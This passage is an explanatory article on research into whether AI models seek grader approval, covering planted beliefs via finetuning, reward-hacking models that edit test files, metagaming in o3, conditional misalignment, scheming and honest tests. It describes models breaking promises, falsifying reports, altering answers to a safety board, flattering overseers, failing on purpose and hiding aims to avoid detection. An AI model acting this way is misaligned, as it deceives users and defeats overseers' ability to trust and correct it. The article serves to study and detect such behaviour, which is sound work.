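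The probabilities account for the limited number of programs, but not for differences between finetuning runs. The researchers trained each setting only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%, a small spread compared with most of the gaps. But the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs might differ more.

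Later checkpoints were also more likely to think of the planted beliefs, and a model can't deliberately act on a preference it doesn't recall. In the tasks with moral conflicts, the share of answers with the longest reasoning that mentioned a planted preference rose from about 1% at the first checkpoint to 11% at the last. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still rose. That result is only weakly reassuring, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets. It is also unclear what the filter should remove, since a model that cares more about its grader will probably think about it more often.

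Another possibility is that programming makes a model think of graders more than of users or executives, and that this effect is stronger in models that program better. The researchers suggested testing this by pitting the grader against Python's official style guide, but had not yet done so.

### Promises and planted beliefs

A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so the researchers also applied the method to honesty. In one task, a model has to edit a file but needs a supervisor's permission to use the editing tool. To get permission, it must promise never to use the tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking its promise.

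One copy of the model read documents saying that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy read documents with these preferences reversed. The researchers ran each copy about 300 times and counted how often it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Log-odds gap |
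|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Reversing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A model with a stable commitment to honesty would have kept its promise in both conditions, and a model that followed its developer would have shown the opposite pattern. The late checkpoint was mostly honest when it believed honesty earned reward, even though its documents described a developer who wanted the task finished.

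In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that it should make the promise and edit the file anyway, because the grader runs automatic tests that would fail if it kept its word. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

The late checkpoint's behaviour changed little when SDF planted the belief that the grader wanted the task finished. Planting the opposite belief did change its behaviour, which suggests that it already acted as though finishing the task was what counted. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect regardless of who was said to value it.

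In a second task, the model faced penalties unless it falsified reports for a regulator. Again the planted beliefs made little difference to the early checkpoint but a large difference to the late one.

### Models trained to exploit their tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model may do this out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without taking its grader into account. A model that hacks because it optimizes for high scores should also change its coding style when it learns what its grader prefers.

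Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on programming tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b and the other a version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Højmark and colleagues had no part in training them, so they provide a more independent check than the three model organisms the team built itself.

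The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model used list comprehensions on short Python tasks when the grader preferred them, averaged over the three opposing parties.

| Model | Original version | Trained to reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the training taught a broader tendency to please the grader. Redwood already had the impression that its version of gpt-oss-120b sought reward more strongly than its version of Kimi K2.5, and the gaps are consistent with that. The gaps were also larger after reward-hacking training on most of the other tasks, but on the promise task some of Kimi K2.5's gaps were smaller or negative. Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote error-handling code in that task, whatever its documents said, so its results there are very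 uncertain.

### Ways the measurement can mislead

The researchers adjusted the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. For a new model, a gap of zero could therefore mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that SDF failed. Even a model that recalls a planted belief when asked may not think of it during a task. The researchers suspect this happens more in complicated tasks, but most of their tasks were short.

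A large gap could also arise because the documents about graders were more convincing than those about users, which would make every model appear to favour graders. The researchers matched the documents for length, number and tone, but can't rule out subtler differences. However, the same documents produced different gaps at different checkpoints, which a fixed difference between documents can't easily explain. The evidence for a rising trend still comes from a single training run.

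SDF also creates a new model, but the researchers are drawing conclusions about the original. If training on the documents changed more than the planted beliefs, the gap may reflect those other changes. The parties they compared may also not include whatever influences the model most, such as OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave.

A large gap does not show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any reward can fit any behaviour also still applies, so the method needs the modest assumption that a model's behaviour is a sensible response to its beliefs.

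### How deeply a model holds an implanted belief

The belief itself is difficult to check. One of the organisms aimed to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law preferred list comprehensions and that the leadership preferred for-loops, it correctly stated the leadership's preference 99% of the time. In one detailed analysis, it correctly stated EU law's preference only 31% of the time. In 18% of the answers about EU law, the model recalled both preferences, reasoned about what the leadership would like to hear, and gave the wrong one.

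After being retrained on the EU documents alone, the organism answered every question about EU law correctly. The documents could therefore teach the belief, and the earlier errors came partly from the organism's aim. This makes a model's aim harder to infer, because an observer needs to know what the model believes, but the aim can distort what the model reports about its beliefs.

Two papers from autumn 2026 examined implanted beliefs more generally. Models that learn to reward hack can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by helping malicious users or undermining oversight. Telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable can prevent this. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether using SDF to implant the same idea before that training would work too.

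The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this. It defended the idea in debates and under hostile prompts, and judged its own hacked solutions more favourably than the original model did. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which taught it to hack.

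The model that had seen the documents became more misaligned than models that had not. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of bad behaviour, while five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable kept the score close to that of models that had never learned to hack.

In a second experiment, SDF did shape what the model learned later. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not make. After learning to hack, the model gave answers based on consequences much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add new associations that carry through later training, but that at this scale it can't override an existing one. They tested only one model, and more documents or a different kind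 of finetuning might have worked better.

Højmark and colleagues did not train the model further after SDF in their test, so this failure doesn't directly contradict their results. It does weaken the argument that passing behavioural tests shows a model has absorbed a belief. The beliefs about programming style are probably less prone to this failure, because a model is unlikely to have strong existing views about whether graders like double quotation marks, though it may well have views about whether they reward honesty.

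Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for an alternative to SDF that wouldn't require a new round of training for every set of beliefs. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, and each document began with its fact inside a special tag. They hoped the model would learn to believe any new fact that appeared in the tag. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model.

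Ordinary SDF produced beliefs that held up better when someone argued with the model. Sutradhar and Roger also translated the models' internal activity into words and counted those that signal disbelief, such as "false" and "mistaken". These words were common when the original model processed a false fact, but rare when a model trained with SDF processed the false fact it had learned, which suggests that the trained model didn't internally represent the claim as false. However, SDF also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, so the training had changed more than the intended belief.

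These tests concerned facts about the world, such as a false capital of Canada. For facts about a model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believes them, because behaviour can't distinguish belief from playing along with what the model was told. Beliefs about a grader are of this kind. The two opposed sets of documents offer some protection, since a model that was only playing along would have equal reason to play along with users and with the grader. But even if the model still favoured the grader, what it does while playing along might not predict what it would do if it believed the documents.

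### Mistakes about graders that nobody planted

Models also form beliefs about what graders reward, and some of these are wrong. In a 2026 post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, as when a player in a tabletop game uses knowledge that their character doesn't have. They studied how often metagaming appeared as o3 learned to solve problems.

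One example is a test in which a model should refuse dangerous instructions. The model may work out that it is being tested, wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, and obey. Obeying displeases the grader, so an observer who saw only the action might rule out reward-seeking. The model's written reasoning shows that it was trying to please the grader and misjudged what the grader wanted. A model that ignored its grader might also obey, but for other reasons.

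As o3's training went on, metagaming became more common in tests of both its abilities and its conduct. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because on the log-falsification task metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Late in training, the model also used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it. A search for the word "grader" would have missed some of this reasoning, and the researchers found the other words only by reading many transcripts.

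Thinking about the grader did not always change what the model did. In one task, a model fills in a private survey about the powers it would like in a future deployment, and must then give a copy to a safety board. During training, o3 considered more and more possibilities for what the task might reward, and in one case planned to give whichever answers "will produce 'CORRECT'". But its rate of misaligned actions, such as giving the board altered answers, ended up close to where it had started. Because a model may reason about its grader without acting on that reasoning, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about the grader and observe its behaviour.

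Some mistakes of this kind show up in actions. When Højmark and colleagues asked the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b a simple question about a preference it had learned, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 attempts and instead tried to look the answer up in a code repository, on the web or in hidden instructions, none of which it could reach. The researchers attribute this to training that had taught it to look for information about its grader. A habit of searching before answering would produce the same mistake, and nobody tested which explanation was right by changing the model's beliefs.

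OpenAI also compared the last checkpoint of this training with the released o3, which had also gone through safety training. In a task where the model can't fix some software and may falsely claim that it has, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a question-answering task where a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest about the logs for good reasons, or it may have learned what the grader rewards and stopped writing down that it was thinking about it. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell these possibilities apart.

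## When errors stop revealing the objective

As a system that aims for approval gets better at predicting what its overseers will approve, it makes fewer errors that reveal its objective, so an observer has to ask more questions to work out what that objective is.

### How many questions an observer needs

A question is revealing if a system that aims for approval and one that aims for truth tend to answer it differently. In the example of the mistaken reviewer, a chatbot that aims for approval repeats the reviewer's mistake 80% of the time, and one that aims for truth repeats it 10% of the time. Each repeated mistake therefore multiplies the odds that the chatbot aims for approval rather than truth by 8, and each correct answer divides them by 4.5.

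Natural logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The unit is then the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. A match adds ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and a correct answer subtracts ln 4.5, or 1.50 nats. If the chatbot does aim for approval, the average is

0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50 ≈ 1.36 nats per revealing question.

A Bayes factor of 100 corresponds to ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats of evidence, so the observer needs about 4.61/1.36 ≈ 3.4 revealing questions at 1.36 nats each. Both kinds of system answer the other questions alike, so those questions provide no evidence, and the total number needed depends on how common the revealing ones are.

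| Share of questions that are revealing | Questions needed for a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 34 |
| 1 in 100 | about 340 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,400 |

These are averages, and a short test can fall short by chance. With four revealing questions, the factor passes 100 only if the chatbot matches the reviewer at least three times, which an approval-aimed chatbot does 82% of the time. If the chatbot aims at truth, each revealing question gives about 1.15 nats in the other direction, so reaching the same confidence takes slightly more questions.

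An observer can shorten the search by writing revealing questions, for example by inventing a reviewer who believes something false. But *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good motives to gain power, warns that sufficiently advanced systems may detect such "traps", inputs that try to fool a system into showing its aims. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reasoning about oversight is why a late checkpoint of o3 did not look more reward-seeking than an early one when they only described the grader in the prompt.

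### Errors that only a better-informed observer can see

A skilled system that aims for approval still copies its overseers' mistakes, and more reliably than a less skilled one. If the chatbot matches the reviewer's wrong answers 99% of the time instead of 80%, each revealing question gives 2.22 nats of evidence instead of 1.36, and about two questions are enough for a Bayes factor of 100.

But the observer must know that the overseer is wrong. Before the 2019 update, an observer who relied on the 2011 review would have marked the chatbot's agreement with the doctor as correct. If a truth-aimed chatbot had concluded from the trials that the drugs probably help a little, the same observer would have marked its answer as wrong.

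*Fitness-Seekers*, a Redwood Research essay on AI systems whose aims centre on doing well in training and selection, suggests keeping some high-quality oversight out of training and using it only for testing. A hospital could train the chatbot on ordinary doctors' ratings, then have a panel of specialists check a sample of its answers. The hospital would pay for the specialists' time and give up the chance to improve the chatbot with its best ratings. If it later trains on the specialists' ratings, the chatbot can learn to predict those too, and the hospital will need better-informed judges for the next test.

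On some tasks no better judge exists. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such systems will put effort only into the parts of a task that someone might check. Suppose the chatbot summarizes 200 trials for a doctor who can check the headline figures but not the judgments about which trials to trust. An approval-aimed chatbot might get the figures right and be careless about the judgments. But Redwood Research points out that a system could show the same pattern because it received little useful feedback on tasks that are hard to check. Careless work on unchecked parts is therefore weak evidence that a system optimizes for approval.

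### Errors that a system learns from its overseers

A system whose objective is good outcomes may still make its overseers' mistakes, because it learned from them what a good outcome is. For example, a chatbot aimed at patients' recovery might never hear from patients again, and so learn which treatments work from doctors' ratings. If patients who suffer side effects from one treatment tend to go to another clinic, the doctors will overrate that treatment. The chatbot will then overrate it too and recommend it too often.

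Asking each question without the user's opinion, as Christophe and colleagues do, doesn't help here, because the sincere chatbot would recommend the treatment either way, and so would an approval-aimed one that had learned what its graders usually like. If the sincere chatbot repeats the doctors' mistake 75% of the time and the approval-aimed one does so 80% of the time, each revealing question gives about 0.007 nats of evidence. Reaching a Bayes factor of 100 then takes about 660 revealing questions instead of 3.4.

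*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened. It shows that several different rewards can fit their feedback equally well, and that some of these are unsafe. In a simple invented case, the doctors value a recovery at r points and a harmful side effect at h points. When a patient doesn't come back, they think there is a 90% chance that the patient recovered, and they give the treatment 8 points:

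0.9r + 0.1h = 8.

The doctors' real values, r = 10 and h = −10, satisfy this equation, but so do r = 8 and h = 8. A chatbot with the second set of values would not mind harming patients as long as they stayed away.

One reply is to model what the overseers believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proves that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluators' beliefs vary enough across the things they observe. Suppose some patients who stay away also buy strong painkillers, and the doctors then think that recovery and harm are equally likely and give 0 points. The second equation is 0.5r + 0.5h = 0, and together the two have only one solution, r = 10 and h = −10. If the developer finds that 40% of the patients who stay away have been harmed, and not 10% as the doctors assume, the treatment is worth

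0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points,

not the 8 points the doctors gave it.

The drawback is that the developer must know what the doctors believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that nobody can model these beliefs exactly and proposes looser models that can represent every pattern of feedback consistent with the true beliefs.

Overseers can also be wrong about the system itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected which of its behaviours they preferred. A reviewer who assumes that a robot never slips might prefer a fast route along a ledge to a slower route away from it, and a robot trained on that preference would keep falling. An observer could easily mistake those falls for clumsiness or a taste for risk.

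A sincere system need not inherit all of its overseers' mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a theoretical paper on strong models that learn from weaker supervisors, explains that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In two imaginary worlds, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's expected error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest error. So when a system repeats some of its overseers' mistakes and corrects others, the pattern may reflect only which mistakes it can represent. Training time may matter as well. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that some accounts credit a student's success to stopping its training before it fully absorbs the supervisor's errors. If they are right, a system might match its overseers'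 mistakes more closely as training goes on, with no change in its aim.

Once someone has discovered a mistake, new evidence can help distinguish inherited errors from approval-seeking. The developer could give the chatbot the other clinic's records and tell it that its graders will never see them. A sincere chatbot should then stop recommending the treatment, whereas one seeking approval has no reason to. But this works only if the chatbot believes the developer's claim about the graders.

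An observer could also look for evidence inside the model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, probes read out correct answers from models trained to make errors, even on harder problems than those used to train the probes. An observer might therefore train a probe on questions that people can answer and apply it to questions that they can't. If the probe finds the right answer inside a chatbot that repeats the doctors' wrong one, an inherited false belief is unlikely to explain the error. This method requires access to the model's internal activity. A probe trained on the doctors' labels could also learn to predict what the doctors would say, which would make it a version of the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described.

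### Corrections that remove the symptom

A developer who finds that the chatbot repeats doctors' mistakes about antibiotics will probably train it to give the conclusion of the 2019 review. If the chatbot aims at approval, this may teach it only that its graders have read the review, so the error disappears but the aim remains. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may update only a model's beliefs about what is rewarded. Redwood Research expects such a system to respond to correction after very few examples, since it only has to learn what now earns a high score. A fast correction therefore does not show that the developer has fixed the aim.

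Correcting bad behaviour can also make the next test less informative. Carlsmith describes two ways naive training against bad behaviour can go wrong. Some systems may care about having their behaviour reinforced, so they have no reason to misbehave in a test that always ends in a penalty. Others may learn caution, for example by tampering with their scores only when they expect nobody to find out. Redwood Research adds that developers who keep selecting against visible reward-seeking may end up with a system that wants to be deployed and will give up reward to avoid being noticed. This is an argument about future systems, not an observation, but companies racing one another would have a commercial reason to keep training until the warning signs disappeared.

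Experiments on existing models show that a correction can work on standard tests and fail elsewhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes models misbehave on unrelated questions. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, found that when training could not distinguish a model that always followed a policy from one that followed it only under observation, the gap between the model's observed and unobserved behaviour grew. They had first given the model traits that made this likely, and they attribute the effect to the combination of the traits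 and the training.

Developers can check how deep a correction goes by continuing to train the model on something else. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) evaluates a correction by whether the behaviour stops at once, whether it comes back after further training, and whether the model keeps its general abilities. For the second test, it continues training the model on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning and repeatedly checks for the old behaviour. This adds a training run for every correction. If the behaviour returns, the correction was shallow, but the behaviour could as easily have come from a habit as from an aim. Even if it doesn't return, a cue that nobody tried could still trigger it.

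### Aims that change with the context

A system may optimize different things in different situations. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversation had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but 25.0% were misaligned when the prompt asked for the answer formatted as a Python string.

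Telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable can stop it from spreading, but this method had a similar weakness. Prompts that resembled the original permission could set off the misbehaviour, even when they meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues note that their experiments are small and artificial, and that these methods still often reduced misbehaviour overall. The experiments tested misbehaviour in general, not approval-seeking, but they suggest that an average over many situations can hide one in which a system acts very differently.

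Suppose a chatbot aims at truth in medical conversations and at approval when a request looks like a programming test. An observer who assumes it has one objective throughout asks it 90 revealing medical questions and 10 revealing programming questions. At the earlier rates, the chatbot would repeat the reviewer's mistake 9 times in medicine and 8 times in programming.

| Questions | Matches | Correct answers | Evidence |
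|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 together | 17 | 83 | About 89 nats in favour of truth |
| Medicine | 9 | 81 | About 103 nats in favour of truth |
| Programming | 8 | 2 | About 14 nats in favour of approval |

The pooled result makes the observer almost certain of a conclusion that is false for programming. Separating the questions by context corrects this but takes many more questions. If the observer tests 50 contexts and needs 3.4 revealing questions in each, that is 170 revealing questions, or about 170,000 questions in total if only one in 1,000 is revealing. The observer must also guess which contexts matter, whereas Dubiński and colleagues could choose a fishing trip because they had written the fish recipes.

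What looks like a change of aim may be a change in the system's beliefs. As Redwood Research points out, a system with mixed motives may give approval less weight when it thinks nobody is training or modifying it. Suppose a chatbot values agreeing with a doctor at 1 point if someone is rating it, and values telling the truth at 0.2 points in any case. If it thinks the chance of a rating is p, it agrees with a mistaken doctor when

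p × 1 > 0.2,

so it flatters whenever it thinks the chance is above 20%. Its motives are the same in every conversation. Another chatbot might always act as though someone were rating it, however unlikely that seemed, and it would flatter everywhere. An observer could distinguish a belief-dependent mixture from two separate aims by changing only what the chatbot believes about being rated. This requires either a convincing message or another round of finetuning.

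A system's aims could also change during use, without further training by its developers. Redwood Research worries that an unusual goal could arise in one copy of a system and spread to others through shared memory or documents. Errors collected before release might then reflect an aim the system no longer has. Repeating the tests during use would help, but it is expensive and may come too late.

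### Approval for its own sake or for something else

Even an observer who establishes that a system seeks approval may not know why. Carlsmith compares AI systems to engineers who get good performance reviews. One enjoys good reviews for their own sake, which Carlsmith calls a terminal motive. Another has an instrumental motive, wanting good reviews to get a raise and buy a nicer house. A third only wants to make good widgets, and gets good reviews as a result. Unlike the reversed goals in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, all three motives are plausible, so ordinary assumptions about rational behaviour can't exclude any of them.

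*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a general reason to expect this ambiguity. Training keeps whichever patterns of thought lead to the behaviour it selects, and very different patterns can lead to the same behaviour. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three such patterns. A system may want to be selected, or want something close to that, such as reward. It may want long-term power and seek selection as a means to it. Or it may have a collection of narrower habits, such as flattering users and writing code that handles only the test cases. All three kinds of system would exploit a flawed test in training, but they could act differently afterwards.

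| Motive | Behaviour in training | Response to a credible offer of a high score for openly bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the score itself | Gives whatever scores highest | Takes the offer |
| Wants power later and uses the score as a means | Gives whatever scores highest | May refuse, to avoid exposure |
| Has habits that training rewarded | Gives whatever scores highest | Probably follows its habits |

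Carlsmith calls the offer in the last column an honest test. The developer arranges the system's real options, without deceiving it, so that the system can best pursue its aim by revealing it. For example, the developer might give the system control of its own scoring process inside an isolated computer and watch whether it gives itself the maximum score. A system that optimizes only the current score loses nothing by doing so.

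Honest tests, in which the developer makes the system a real offer, are less reliable when the system wants something other than reward in the long run. The developer may not know what to offer, and the system may expect to gain more by waiting, so a refusal could come from a trustworthy system or from one that is waiting. The system also has to believe the offer, which is harder if the developer has deceived it in other tests. If the developer trains against whatever the tests reveal, Redwood Research expects a reward-seeking system to learn that they aren't really honest. Developers could protect the method by keeping their promises and leaving the results out of training, but they would still have to decide what to do with a system they know has a bad aim.

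Deliberate failure is another possible clue to a system's objective. People can often check a mathematical proof that they could not have written. A system that optimizes only its current score should do its best on such a task, while one with longer-term plans might fail on purpose to hide its ability. But an observer who can't do the task has no easy way to tell a deliberate failure from a genuine one.

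Wanting the score for its own sake can take more than one form, too. In reinforcement learning, training typically reinforces an action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward and γ is the discount rate. If one reward arrives at the end of a task and γ is 1, every action in the task has the same return. As Redwood Research explains, a system that cares about the reward for the whole task then behaves just like one that cares only about the return on its current action. A developer could separate them with a different scoring rule. Suppose that admitting an earlier mistake earns the chatbot 1 point now but makes the doctor take 2 points off the score for its earlier reply. A chatbot that cares about the whole task loses a point overall by admitting the mistake and keeps quiet. One that cares only about its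 current reply gains a point and admits it.

A system may also have mixed motives, like an engineer who enjoys good reviews and also wants the raise. Carlsmith thinks the useful question is whether the desire for later power is strong enough to make the system hide its aims, fail on purpose or support a takeover. An honest test can't settle this, because it mainly detects the stronger motive. Redwood Research expects a system that mostly wants reward to take the offer even if it also has a weak desire for long-term power. That weak desire could still lead it to sabotage its developers' work when it was unlikely to be caught and would lose almost no reward.
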